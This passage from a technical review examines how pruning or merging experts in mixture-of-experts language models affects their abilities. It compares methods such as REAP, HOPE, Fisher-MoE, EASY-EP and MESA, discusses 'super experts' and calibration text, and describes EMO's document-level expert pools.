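In models with many experts, r varies about as much as it can. With uniform routing in Qwen3-30B-A3B, any two experts run together for 0.3% of tokens, while exactly one of them runs for about 12%. When only one runs, r is either 0 or 1, and the merged expert mixes in the output of the expert that was not selected. Merging the pair affects about 12% of tokens, whereas deleting one of them affects about 6%. The error for an affected token may be smaller with merging, and Lasby and colleagues acknowledge that neither approach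 is better in every case.

This calculation favors merging because it averages the experts' outputs, while real methods average their weights. Since experts are not linear, averaging their weights can produce a function unlike either of the originals. Lasby and colleagues found that the weights of experts grouped for merging in Qwen3-30B-A3B differed much more than a model's weights differ before and after instruction training. Rearranging the experts' neurons to align them better did not close the gap.

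They also recorded the experts' average outputs on web text and plotted them in two dimensions. In models with many experts, merging pulled the outputs towards the centre, and in late layers it shrank their spread by a factor of up to 100. Pruning left fewer points on the plot but didn't move those of the surviving experts. HC-SMoE, one of the merging methods they tested, left many experts unmerged and put tens of others into a few huge groups, so part of its success came from keeping important experts intact, as pruning does. When they limited each group to 32 experts, the merged models became much worse at programming.

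### Experts that work in combination

REAP scores each expert separately, but deleting half of a layer's experts removes about four of the eight that a typical token uses. Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Pruning of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, account for the combined loss from deleting several experts together. Suppose two deleted experts would each have contributed an output of length 1. The squared losses total 1 + 1 = 2 if the experts served different tokens, but (1 + 1)² = 4 if they served the same token and their outputs pointed the same way.

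Their method, HOPE, records a table F with one row and one column per expert:

Fᵢⱼ = average of gᵢ‖fᵢ‖ × gⱼ‖fⱼ‖ over the tokens for which both experts run

The entries on the diagonal, where i = j, measure individual importance, much as REAP does. The others measure how much two experts contribute together. HOPE then looks for a list p, with a 1 for each expert to delete and a 0 for each one to keep, that minimises

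pᵀFp = Σ pᵢpⱼFᵢⱼ

for a given number of deletions. Suppose experts 1 and 2 each have a diagonal entry of 1.0 and expert 3 has 1.2. The entry for the pair 1 and 2 is 0.9, and the entries for the other pairs are 0.1. Judged separately, experts 1 and 2 look least important, but deleting both costs 1.0 + 1.0 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8. Deleting 1 and 3 costs only 1.0 + 1.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 2.4. When Tseng and colleagues set all the entries off the diagonal to zero, HOPE chose the same experts as REAP.

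They prove an upper bound on the squared substitution error using a quantity of this form, but the bound is loose. It multiplies the quantity that HOPE minimises by (1 + ρ)², where ρ is the ratio of the longest expert output to the shortest. If that ratio is 10, the factor is 121. F also contains only lengths, so two experts whose outputs partly cancel get the same entry as two that reinforce each other.

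HOPE's proof applies to an average over all tokens, but the version in use averages only over tokens for which both experts in a pair run. This gives rare pairs much more influence. In GLM-4.5-Air, which has 128 experts per layer, the off-diagonal entries, which represent interactions between experts, were on average a third as large as the diagonal entries, which represent individual experts. Deleting half the experts involves 64 diagonal entries and 4,032 off-diagonal ones, so the interactions would total about 21 times the individual terms. With an average over all tokens and uniform routing, they would total only about 1.2 times the individual terms. The main evidence for HOPE is therefore its results.

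Tseng and colleagues compared five pruning methods on three models with 35 to 122 billion parameters, in 54 combinations of model, calibration data, benchmark and pruning rate. HOPE had the best average rank, 2.07. Its lead was clearest at the highest pruning rates, where its average rank was 1.58, compared with 2.42 for REAP, the next best. On SWE-Bench Pro, in which a model solves realistic software problems over many steps, HOPE beat REAP in every test at those rates, by 2.8% on average and 6.1% at most. At lower rates HOPE's advantage was small, and other methods sometimes did better.

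Pruned models with similar average scores can have very different abilities. HOPE and REAP each used programming text to choose half the experts of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for deletion, and the resulting models averaged 42.9 and 43.0 over eight benchmarks. But the HOPE model scored 48 on a programming test and 30 on MMLU, while the REAP model scored 28 and 50. Both models were the same size and came from the same original, so which abilities remained depended heavily on which experts each method kept. Both methods treat each layer separately and ignore how errors in one layer change the routing in the next.

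### Super experts

A few experts matter far more than these averages would suggest. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, disabled three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, one in each of layers 1, 2 and 3. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 8.70 to 59.86. Disabling three random experts gave 8.71, and three random experts from the same layers gave 8.70. (The team skipped the experts whenever the router chose them, so no substitutes ran.)

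Removing the experts also lowered the model's scores on other tests. With reasoning turned off, its score fell from 90% to 42% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 78% to 56% on MMLU. With reasoning on, its score fell from 88% to 1.4% on a harder mathematics test, and it produced repetitive text until it reached the length limit. DeepSeek-R1 has ten such experts among 15,677. Removing them lowered its average over five difficult tests from 76% to 2%, but raised its perplexity only from 3.33 to 5.18.

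The weights an attention head gives to the tokens it can read must add up to 1, even when none of those tokens contains anything useful. Trained models commonly put the surplus on the first token of the text, which researchers call an attention sink. The sink depends on a few enormous numbers that the super experts produce in the first token's running vector. The router gives these experts very high scores for the first token. Their largest output values were 744, 540 and 430, while no other expert in the model exceeded 64. The running vector carries these values to later layers.

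When Su and colleagues disabled all three experts, the enormous values disappeared, and the first token lost about 90% of the attention it normally received. That attention went to other tokens, so attention heads that should have added almost nothing mixed in irrelevant information. The effect continues through the whole model and reaches every token that follows.

The super experts were the same in the base model and in the version trained to follow instructions, and the same for English web text, Chinese exam questions, mathematics and code. This makes it very unlikely that they store knowledge of any subject. Deleting them disrupts a process that all subjects rely on, so the collapse is not evidence that those three experts stored arithmetic or facts.

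These experts are another reason not to judge an expert's importance by how often it runs. An expert that runs mainly for the first token of each text would rank low by use count, but its huge outputs would give it a high REAP score. This may partly explain why pruning by use count sometimes ruins a model completely, although Su and colleagues did not test that.

### Twelve neurons

Small groups of neurons can be just as important. He, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Less is MoE*, ranked the neurons in the experts of Qwen1.5-MoE by a measure based on Fisher information, which estimates how strongly a small change in a weight would alter the model's predictions. For each neuron, they summed the squared gradients of all its weights and averaged the result over 128 GSM8K problems. They then set the top 12 neurons to zero, out of 1.35 million by their count. (An appendix gives 2.03 million, which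 fits the model's 24 layers of 60 experts.)

| Test | Original model | Without the 12 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 35.9% | 0.8% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 13.0% | 1.1% |
| Programming, average of two tests | 28.6% | 10.7% |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 30.7% | 23.6% |
| Knowledge, average of three tests | 59.8% | 56.7% |

These results do not show that arithmetic resides in the 12 neurons and facts elsewhere, because removing the neurons also hurt programming, and the tests differ in format as well as subject. The mathematics and programming tests require a long answer, while the knowledge tests are multiple-choice and require a single token. Without the 12 neurons, the model repeated itself or the question in 31% of its GSM8K answers and left 7.5% empty.

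He and colleagues trace this to the same mechanism that the super experts support. The 12 neurons have unusually large activations, up to 450 times the median. Without them, the first token's share of attention in the middle layers fell by about 70%. In this state, a model can apparently still pick the right letter but cannot keep a long answer coherent. This explanation is likely but not certain, because He and colleagues did not disable 12 other neurons with equally large activations for comparison. The Fisher measure also automatically gives higher scores to such neurons, because the gradient of a neuron's output weights is proportional to its activation.

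Larger sets of neurons give a better idea of how abilities are distributed. He and colleagues ranked the neurons separately for each of eight tests and kept the top half each time. About 4.9% of the neurons were in the top half for all eight tests, compared with the 0.4% expected if the rankings were unrelated. Removing this shared group reduced every score almost to zero. Another 4% were in the bottom half every time, and removing them did little harm, apart from a drop from 13.0% to 8.7% on MATH.

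Their pruning method, Fisher-MoE, builds on this by keeping every expert and deleting the lowest-ranked neurons. They argue that important neurons are scattered through all the experts, so deleting whole experts inevitably removes some important neurons. Qwen1.5-MoE scored 35% on GSM8K and 50% on MMLU after losing half the neurons in each expert, compared with 18% and 38% after losing half its experts, chosen by the same measure.

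The advantage of deleting neurons over deleting whole experts was much smaller in newer models with more and smaller experts. On six tests of mathematics and science, Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 63.5% after neurons were deleted and 60.6% after experts were deleted. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the averages were 75.8% and 75.2%. With either method, the pruned models scored higher than the unpruned ones, which averaged 51.3% and 70.8% respectively. Deleting weights almost certainly did not add mathematical knowledge, and He and colleagues suggest that it removed habits that had kept the models from using knowledge they already contained.

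## What pruned mixture-of-experts models can and cannot still do

The first attempts to delete experts went well. Lasby and colleagues, surveying earlier work, report that in 2023 Koishekenov and colleagues deleted up to 80% of a translation model's experts with good results and no further training. In 2024 Xudong Lu and colleagues pruned Mixtral one layer at a time, comparing possible subsets of each layer's experts and keeping the one whose output was closest to the full layer's. There are only 70 ways to keep four of eight experts, but about 2.4 × 10³⁷ ways to keep 64 of 128, so later methods usually score each expert instead. Around the same time, Zeliang Zhang and colleagues looked for groups of similar experts and pruned within them.

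These results, which encouraged the view that many experts are redundant, came from translation models that perform only one task. General models perform many tasks. Later studies tested more of these and found that the same pruned model could do very well on one and fail at another.

### Half the experts, chosen with programming text

Lasby and colleagues used their method, REAP, to delete half the experts in each layer of seven models. They scored the experts by running the models on programming exercises and, for the two largest models, also on examples of software repair and calls to external tools. The table gives average accuracy before and after pruning.

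| Model | Experts per layer | Programming | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 384 | 63.1% → 62.4% | 78.0% → 64.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 160 | 63.6% → 61.9% | 75.0% → 69.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 55.8% → 54.1% | 72.1% → 50.3% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 128 | 58.0% → 51.5% | 74.7% → 55.4% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 64 | 52.3% → 44.1% | 72.1% → 57.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 16 | 52.2% → 47.2% | 73.8% → 68.9% |
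| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 | 29.6% → 16.5% | 73.6% → 67.3% |

In the five models with at least 64 experts per layer, pruning preserved programming ability better than multiple-choice performance. Mixtral and Llama-4-Scout lost more of their programming ability, although the same programming text was used to choose which experts to keep. This may be because a model with a few large experts cannot separate programming from everything else, so no half of its experts suits programming especially well. Two models are too few to establish this, and Mixtral was weak at programming before pruning.

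Qwen3-30B-A3B also kept most of its mathematical ability (88.7% before pruning, 85.7% after) and somewhat less of its creative writing ability (81.1 before, 71.8 after, as scored by another model). Lasby and colleagues chose which experts to remove using mathematical text for the first test and stories for the second, so the three scores come from three different pruned models.

It is tempting to read the multiple-choice column as a measure of knowledge. It averages eight tests, and only about half of them depend mainly on stored facts. These are the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B:

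| Test | What the model has to do | Guessing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | answer exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 77.9% | 49.6% |
| ARC-Easy | answer easier school science questions | 25% | 79.0% | 50.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | answer harder school science questions | 25% | 56.3% | 35.4% |
| OpenBookQA | apply elementary science facts | 25% | 45.4% | 30.9% |
| HellaSwag | choose the most plausible continuation | 25% | 77.8% | 48.1% |
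| BoolQ | answer yes or no about a given passage | 50% | 88.7% | 73.7% |
| RTE | decide whether one sentence follows from another | 50% | 81.6% | 56.1% |
| WinoGrande | work out which noun a gap refers to | 50% | 70.2% | 58.4% |

Scores fell by an average of 23 points on the first four tests and 21 on the last four. On RTE, which supplies both sentences and requires hardly any outside knowledge, the pruned model scored little better than chance. So the model lost facts, or access to them, and also became worse at handling ordinary prose, two losses that the average score doesn't distinguish.

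Programming scores also do not reliably show how well a pruned model will do other tasks. After Kimi-K2 lost half its experts, its score on repairing real software rose slightly, from 55.4% to 57.6%, but its score on multi-turn tool use fell from 35.5% to 16.4%. Qwen3-Coder-480B's tool-use score hardly changed. The calibration text for both models included tool calls, so Kimi-K2's loss is not obviously due to a mismatch between the calibration text and the test.

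The choice of test also determines whether merging looks better than pruning. With half the experts gone, the merging method HC-SMoE gave Qwen3-30B-A3B a higher multiple-choice score than REAP did (54.2% against 50.3%). Its programming score was much lower, at 36.4%, and its writing score fell from 81.1 to 0.8. The multiple-choice tests compare the probabilities of the listed answers, so the model never has to write anything. In longer answers, the merged models' predictions started out close to the original's but diverged from them faster than the REAP model's did. Several researchers tested merging only on multiple choice, which would not have revealed these problems.

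Rounding the weights to fewer bits also shrinks a model, and it can do less damage than pruning. Uncompressed, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 81.4% on one pair of programming tests. With all its experts rounded to 4 bits per weight, it scored 80.5%. With half its experts removed and the rest kept at 16 bits, it scored 78.0% and took up twice as much memory as the rounded version. Pruning becomes attractive when the model has to be smaller still. With half its experts removed and the rest rounded to 4 bits, the model scored 77.6%, but it scored only 28.6% when all its experts were kept and rounded to 2 bits, which gives about the same size.

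### The same model with other calibration text

Lasby and colleagues repeated the experiment with general web text instead of programming exercises. They again deleted half the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B, using REAP and EAN, the method that adds up the lengths of an expert's outputs.

| Method | Calibration text | Programming | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAP | programming | 54.1% | 50.3% |
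| REAP | web text | 21.7% | 58.0% |
| EAN | programming | 53.0% | 49.3% |
| EAN | web text | 0% | 66.7% |

Pruning to 64 experts per layer with EAN lowered the original model's multiple-choice score from 72.1% to either 49.3% or 66.7%, depending only on the sample text. The lower score therefore understates what 64 experts per layer can hold. With web text as the sample, using EAN to delete only a quarter of the experts barely lowered the multiple-choice average, to 71.3%, but reduced the programming score to zero.

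A score of exactly zero does not prove that all knowledge of programming was in the deleted quarter. Lasby and colleagues note that most of the models calibrated on web text could not write coherent output in the programming tests. The programming exercises, unlike web text, were formatted as conversations between a user and an assistant. The deleted experts may have handled that format, or the writing of long answers, and a model that fails at either would fail the tests even if it retained knowledge of programming. HC-SMoE, the merging method that did poorly above, still scored 44.9% when calibrated on web text, which was higher than its score when calibrated on programming text. Unlike pruning, merging leaves some trace of every expert in the model.

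Zhou and colleagues found a similar dependence when they deleted neurons instead of experts. They scored each neuron on eleven kinds of text, using the importance measure described earlier, and kept one set of neurons for all eleven. One version of their method ranks neurons by the sum of their scores, and another by their highest score after making scores comparable across the kinds of text. With 75% of the neurons left, the version that sums scores kept 91–98% of the original performance in each of six models, averaged over 13 tests. With 50% left, it kept 61–88%.

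The 61% figure is for Qwen3-30B-A3B, and most of its loss was in tests that require written answers. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, it solved 4.0%. When Zhou and colleagues used the same method to choose the same number of neurons, but with only the five kinds of text in which the model writes an answer, it solved 66.8%. Half the neurons were therefore enough for programming, but the half that scored best across all eleven kinds of text lacked the ones needed for it.

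Removing some neurons from every expert sometimes preserves a better balance of abilities than removing whole experts. Zhou and colleagues pruned GLM-4.7-Flash with the second version of their neuron method and compared it with a version pruned by REAP, which removes whole experts, both with a quarter removed. The two models' programming scores were within 1.2 points of each other. On MMLU, the neuron-pruned model scored 69.4% and the REAP model 61.6%, and on CMMLU, a similar test in Chinese, they scored 68.1% and 55.4%. But for Qwen3-30B-A3B with half removed, REAP did better overall, averaging 60.8% over eleven tests against 52.7% for the better of the two neuron methods.

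### Keeping or removing one subject in DeepSeek-R1

If the sample text matters this much, one can choose text from a single subject to build a smaller model for that subject. Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*. They used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 256 experts per layer and 671 billion parameters. It normally needs two servers with eight processors each, but with half its experts it fits on one of those servers.

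Their method, EASY-EP, needs very little text. For each subject they took 25 problems together with the model's own answers. An expert's score is the sum, over all the tokens it processes, of

gate value × length of its output × (1 − s)

where s is the cosine similarity between the running vector before and after the layer's experts have added their outputs. If the experts barely turn the vector, s is close to 1 and the token hardly counts. Dong and colleagues first checked how stable such choices are, using gate values alone. Five programming problems were enough to identify over 90% of the 128 experts per layer that a larger sample would select, and sets chosen with different mathematics competitions agreed on more than 84%.

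The tests covered mathematics, programming, science, medicine, finance and computer use. The full model averaged 67.2% over eight tests. Pruned models with 128 experts chosen separately for each subject averaged 66.6%. A pruned model with the same 128 experts for all subjects averaged 61.5%. More than half of its total loss came from a test on Chinese financial exams, where the score fell from 82.1% to 58.0%, while the medical score fell by less than two points.

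With only 64 experts per layer, again selected by subject, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 45.2%. It still solved 73% of the problems in one mathematics competition (77% before), but its score on a medical licensing exam fell from 93% to 27%. The pruned R1 may have failed to reach answers on the exam rather than lost medical knowledge. DeepSeek-V3-0324, which has the same architecture but answers without a long reasoning stage, scored 85% on the exam with a quarter of its experts and 88% with all of them. Some cruder pruning methods left R1 with 0%, far below what guessing would earn, so those models evidently produced no valid answers. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) describes a similar breakdown in another reasoning model, Ornith-1.5-122B, after REAP cut it from 256 experts per layer to 64. The model's weights had also been rounded to 2 bits, but the paper attributes the failure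 to the pruning.

Dong and colleagues also ran the opposite test, which comes closest to the definition of a modular model given at the start. They made separate lists of the 128 most important experts per layer for mathematics, programming and science, then deleted only experts that appeared on just one list.

| Experts deleted | Mathematics | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 63.3% | 70.9% |
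| Those specific to mathematics | 67.3% | 65.3% | 69.2% |
| Those specific to programming | 78.7% | 55.7% | 71.7% |
| Those specific to science | 79.3% | 61.1% | 59.1% |

Each deletion mainly hurt its own subject, which is good evidence that DeepSeek-R1's experts are partly specialised. But the model still kept 83–88% of its original score in each subject, so most of what it needs for science, for example, lies in experts that it also uses for mathematics or programming, or in experts that were on none of the lists. The side effects could be larger than the table shows, because the experiment tested only the three subjects used to decide which experts to spare. Performance in other subjects, such as law or cookery, might have fallen more.

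### A model that uses its experts evenly

These methods assume that some experts matter less than others. Kapusuzoglu, Pryor and colleagues (2026), in *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far*, examined gpt-oss-20b, whose router spreads its preferences very evenly. By their account, OpenAI gave the load-balancing penalty a weight of 0.9 in training, compared with about 0.001 for Mixtral. They measured evenness by the entropy of the router's shares for each token,

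H = −Σ πᵢ log₂ πᵢ

where πᵢ is the share of expert i. With 32 experts, H is 5 bits if all the shares are equal and 0 if one expert gets everything. The average for gpt-oss-20b was 91% of the maximum, against 74% for Mixtral.

They deleted a quarter of the experts in several ways. One method adds up the shares the router gives each expert. Their own method, MESA, calculates for each of six kinds of text what fraction of the router's shares would go to the experts marked for deletion. It then raises the scores of the experts that the worst-affected kind uses, and repeats the process about 20 times.

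| | Perplexity on Wikipedia | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Graduate science | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All experts | 126 | 88.9% | 76.7% | 64.5% | 84.0% |
| REAP | 145 | 89.3% | 73.3% | 47.7% | 77.4% |
| Sum of router shares | 83 | 83.2% | 46.7% | 56.9% | 80.3% |
| MESA | 107 | 92.9% | 63.3% | 65.5% | 79.5% |
| Random choice | 41 | 78.5% | 33.3% | 49.8% | 74.8% |

The model pruned with REAP kept its ability in competition mathematics but lost 17 points in science. Pruning by the sum of router shares gave better results in science and on MMLU, but the model lost 30 points in competition mathematics. As in the comparison of HOPE and REAP, which ability survived depended on the scoring rule. In the table, competition mathematics suffered the largest loss under three of the four methods, which contradicts the idea that pruning removes facts first and leaves reasoning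 alone.

Perplexity was a misleading guide for choosing between the methods, since the random choice had by far the best perplexity and the worst mathematics results. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues attribute this to the even routing, but there may be a simpler reason. Even the complete model had a perplexity of 126, while Qwen3-30B-A3B has 8.7 on Wikipedia text. gpt-oss-20b therefore seems to predict plain encyclopedia prose poorly before any pruning, and improving at that need not help it with anything else.

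They conclude that the trade-off between abilities is peculiar to models with evenly spread routing, but some of their own results are evidence against this. Gemma-4-26B-A4B's routing is less even, with an entropy of only about 69% of the maximum. Yet after REAP removed a quarter of its experts, its competition mathematics score fell from 76% to 36% and its science score from 71% to 54%. With MESA, the scores were 72% and 68%. The ranking reversed on Mixtral, so evenness evidently does not predict which method will work. There, REAP kept most of the model's abilities, while MESA cut its school mathematics score from 31% to 3%.

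### Invented facts in fluent text

Most of these tests count right answers. In *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Yamaguchi, Palucha and colleagues (2026) also used three other language models to check whether pruned models' summaries contained statements that the source did not support. They pruned four models in steps of 12.5% of the experts, using six methods and a sample of 128 biomedical exercises.

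With the better methods, biomedical scores mostly held up until half the experts were removed. Many of the biomedical tasks supply the text to summarise, translate or search, so a model can score well on them without remembering much medicine. Accuracy fell earlier on the multiple-choice medical exams, which do require that knowledge, and gpt-oss-20b kept at most 91% of its original score with half its experts removed.

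Outside biomedicine, performance declined from the start of pruning. Removing an eighth of gpt-oss-20b's experts lowered its average score on general tests by 32%. Removing three-eighths raised the share of its news summaries that contained invented content from 1.3% to 11.1%. Qwen3.6-35B, which has 256 experts per layer, tolerated more pruning. Its share rose from 2.7% to 12.2% only after it lost five-eighths of its experts.

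The standard automatic scores for summaries, which compare wording and meaning with a reference text, did not reflect the change, staying within 2% of their original values for all four models up to that point. Even within biomedicine, Nemotron 3 Nano invented content in 45% of one set of summaries after losing half its experts, up from 20%, while those scores dropped only slightly. After losing just a quarter of its experts, one model wrote "mg/ml" where the source had "ng/ml", a millionfold error.

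The counts are rough. Yamaguchi and colleagues had three people check 30 summaries, and their judgments agreed well with the language models' judgments for heavily pruned models but no better than chance for lightly pruned ones. The large increases are therefore believable, but small increases at low pruning levels may not be real.

### Redundant experts or matching tests

Models often do well on tests after losing half their experts, and there are two possible explanations. The deleted experts may have been redundant because others did the same work. Or they may have done work that the tests did not require, since researchers tend to test a pruned model on the kind of text they used to choose which experts to delete. If redundancy were the whole explanation, it should not matter much which text they used or which experts they deleted.

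In *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026), Salim, Wu and colleagues give the strongest evidence that experts are redundant. They pruned gpt-oss-20b with the method that Xudong Lu and colleagues developed for Mixtral, and could remove about half the experts before scores fell below the full model's. Using web text to choose which experts to remove worked about as well as using mathematical problems, even for a mathematics test (38.9% against 40.8%), and using more than a small sample of text brought no consistent benefit. English text alone was enough to preserve performance in seven languages, including Arabic, Japanese and Russian, until the pruning became severe. However, all seven are widely used, and a language that makes up a tiny part of the training text might depend on experts that English rarely activates.

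These results are less reassuring than they seem, because Salim and colleagues were not getting the best out of the full model. It scored only 56% on MMLU in their experiment, against 84% in the tests by Kapusuzoglu and colleagues. Pruning raised the score to 59–62%, which can hardly mean that the model had gained knowledge. A model performing well below its ability can lose a good deal of that ability before its score falls. Every method Kapusuzoglu and colleagues tried for deleting a quarter of the experts lowered the MMLU score by at least 3.7 points.

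Deleting experts at random tests more directly whether they are duplicates, because if they were, it wouldn't matter which ones were deleted. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that deleting a random half of Qwen3.6-35B's experts lowered its performance on biomedical writing tasks by 19%, so the experts in that model overlap considerably. The same test lowered gpt-oss-20b's performance by 75%. DeepSeek-R1's average score fell from 67% to 17% when a random half was deleted, whereas Dong and colleagues had kept it at 67% by choosing carefully which experts to delete.

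How researchers record the routing can matter as well as what text they use. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues used MESA to make two pruned versions of OLMoE, each missing a quarter of its experts. For one they recorded routing while the model was writing, and for the other while it was only reading. On multiple-choice questions that require only reading, the version based on reading averaged 63.6% and the version based on writing 57.3%, compared with 68.6% for the full model. It was a single run, but the difference is larger than one would expect from chance, and it fits Wang and colleagues' finding that gpt-oss-20b uses different late experts for reading a prompt and for writing a response.

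Another experiment by Yamaguchi and colleagues best distinguishes between the two explanations. They used EASY-EP to halve the number of experts in Qwen3.6-35B, first with only biomedical text and then with both biomedical and general text.

| Experts deleted | Calibration text | Biomedical writing tasks | Medical exams | General tests, relative to the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | biomedical | 55.4% | 83.8% | 69% |
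| 50% | biomedical and general | 54.8% | 83.3% | 92% |
| 75% | biomedical | 47.6% | 66.5% | 39% |
| 75% | biomedical and general | 42.4% | 56.3% | 60% |

With 50% of the experts removed, using the mixed text restored most of the general ability with almost no loss in medicine. Half the experts can therefore do nearly everything on these tests, and to that extent the other half is redundant. But the experts are not interchangeable, since the model pruned with biomedical text alone lost 31% of its general ability. At 75%, too few experts remained to preserve both abilities, and improving one partly reduced the other. With the mixed text, the share of research paper summaries that contained invented content also doubled, from 18% to 36%.

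Experts can also be redundant on these tests without being redundant in general. MMLU and the medical exams mostly test facts that textbooks repeat many times, so a model could pass them after losing much of what it knew about minor towns or little-known scientists. The capacity estimate given earlier implies that a model filled to capacity must lose about 48% of its facts when half its experts are removed, no matter how well those experts are chosen. Li's 1,400 questions, which are graded by obscurity, would be a suitable check. If the estimate is right, a pruned model should do much worse than the original on the more obscure levels, even if the calibration text was as varied as possible and the MMLU score barely moved.

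## Models trained so that a few experts suffice for a subject

Nothing in the training of DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-30B-A3B or the other pruned models pushed subjects into separate experts. Their losses might therefore come from the way developers trained them and not from anything unavoidable in how networks store knowledge. One can find out by training two identical models on the same text, one of them with such a push, and then deleting experts from both. Wang and colleagues did this in May 2026 with EMO. (They are Ryan Wang, Akshita Bhagia and Sewon Min. A different Wang led the study of routing geometry.)

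### One pool of experts per document

EMO's training relies on documents usually keeping to one subject. The router picks a pool of experts for each document and sends every token in the document only to experts from that pool. Pools can differ between documents, and the documents don't need subject labels.

Let pₜ be the shares that softmax gives the experts at token t of a document with T tokens. The pool D consists of the d experts with the highest average share:

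D = top d experts by (1/T) Σ pₜ

The model then sets the shares of all experts outside the pool to zero, rescales the remaining shares to add up to 1, and runs the few experts with the largest shares as usual. In this invented example, the document is "The kidneys filter", the pool has two of the four experts, and one expert runs per token.

| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Standard choice | Choice within the pool |
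|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 4 | 2 |
| kidneys | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| filter | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.27 | | |

Experts 1 and 2 have the highest averages, so they form the pool. A standard router would send "The" to expert 4, which might handle that word in every document. Restricted to the pool, the router sends it to expert 2, which therefore has to learn to process "the" in medical text. A pool must learn the grammar and common words in its documents as well as their subject matter, which could allow it to work without the other experts.

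The smaller the pool, the more a document's tokens have to share experts. If the pool size, d, equals the number of experts that run per token, every token in the document uses the same ones, and if d includes all the experts, the model is a standard mixture-of-experts model. Wang and colleagues drew d at random from 8 to 127 for each document. In trial runs, a model trained with a fixed pool of 32 scored 36.6% on MMLU with 32 experts and 33.6% with all of them. Training with random pool sizes raised those scores to 37.0% and 38.1%, respectively.

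Load balancing could have undone the effect. The work of Falke and colleagues suggests that a balancing penalty calculated over only a few documents pushes each document to spread its tokens across many experts, which conflicts with limiting each document to its pool. Wang and colleagues therefore added up each expert's use across all the processors before calculating the penalty, so that the documents had to use all the experts collectively but not individually. Training was unstable with the usual local penalty.

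### The same model with and without pools

EMO and its standard counterpart differ only in their training objective. Each has 14 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active, and 128 experts per layer, including one shared expert. Each runs eight experts per token. Both were trained on the same trillion tokens, followed by a final stage of 50 billion.

The main tests were MMLU, a harder version called MMLU-Pro, and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. Wang and colleagues sorted the MMLU questions into 16 subjects, such as law and physics, and left out a miscellaneous category. For each subject, they ran the model on 40% of the questions, kept the experts with the highest average share in each layer, deleted the other experts, and tested the model on the remaining 60% of the questions.

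When only 25% of the experts were kept, EMO's scores fell by about 1 percentage point and the standard model's by about 10. When 12.5% were kept, they fell by about 3 and 15 points respectively. The table gives EMO's scores without further training. Its last row is for a standard model trained with document pools only for the final 50 billion tokens.

| Experts kept per layer | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | All 128 |
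|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMO, MMLU | 36.1% | 39.9% | 41.4% | 42.5% | 42.8% |
| EMO, MMLU-Pro | 14.7% | 16.6% | 17.6% | 18.2% | 18.5% |
| EMO, GSM8K | 6.9% | 12.2% | 11.7% | 11.0% | 12.0% |
| Pools at the end only, MMLU | 32.1% | 35.4% | 38.8% | 41.3% | 42.3% |

Guessing gets 25% on MMLU, so a small drop matters more for these models than it would for a stronger one. With all its experts, EMO scored 17.8 points above guessing. With 16 experts, an eighth of the total, it scored 14.9 points above, keeping 84% of its lead. With eight experts, it kept 62%. The standard model started at 42.4%, so a drop of 15 points would leave it at 27.4%, barely above guessing.

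The Decoder's *Researchers train AI model that hits near-full performance with just 12.5 percent* reports that the standard model fell from 13.9% to 4.9% on GSM8K, which requires written answers, after losing half its experts. With eight experts, its sample answers repeated numbers such as "2005" until the text ended. EMO with eight experts still wrote coherent sentences but reasoned less well. When asked what four $15 car washes a month cost in a year, it answered $60, the cost for one month.

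EASY-EP, the method Dong and colleagues used to choose experts in DeepSeek-R1, improved the standard model's scores when many experts remained, but the scores still fell sharply as the number shrank. DeepSeek-R1 had shown a similar limit when reduced to a quarter of its experts. EMO did about equally well with either selection method.

The two models had the same architecture and training text, so the training objective must be the main reason the standard model needs nearly all its experts. The model that used pools only at the end of training is further evidence. It used them for less than 5% of its training, but when reduced to 32 experts, it lost 3.5 points on MMLU, which is much closer to EMO's loss than to the standard model's. However, the experiment tested whole subjects, so single facts may still be spread over all the experts for their subject.

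A single example was enough to choose a group of experts about as good as one chosen with the full set, but that example included several solved problems before the question itself (five for MMLU and eight for GSM8K). Without the solved problems, scores fell slightly as the number of examples shrank, and the loss was still modest with five examples. On GSM8K, fewer examples gave better results. Wang and colleagues suggest that averaging over many problems may make the choice less precise.

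### What the groups of experts correspond to

To see how EMO divides work among its experts, Wang and colleagues recorded the routers' shares for the first 100 tokens of 12,000 documents and sorted the tokens into 32 clusters, which an AI tool labeled. EMO's clusters had labels such as "health, medical & wellness", "US politics & elections" and "news reporting", and most tokens from a document fell into the same cluster. The standard model's clusters had labels such as "prepositions", "proper names" and "definite articles", and each document's tokens were spread across many of them. EMO also had a separate cluster for the first tokens of documents. After the first token, the routing usually settled into the pattern for one subject.

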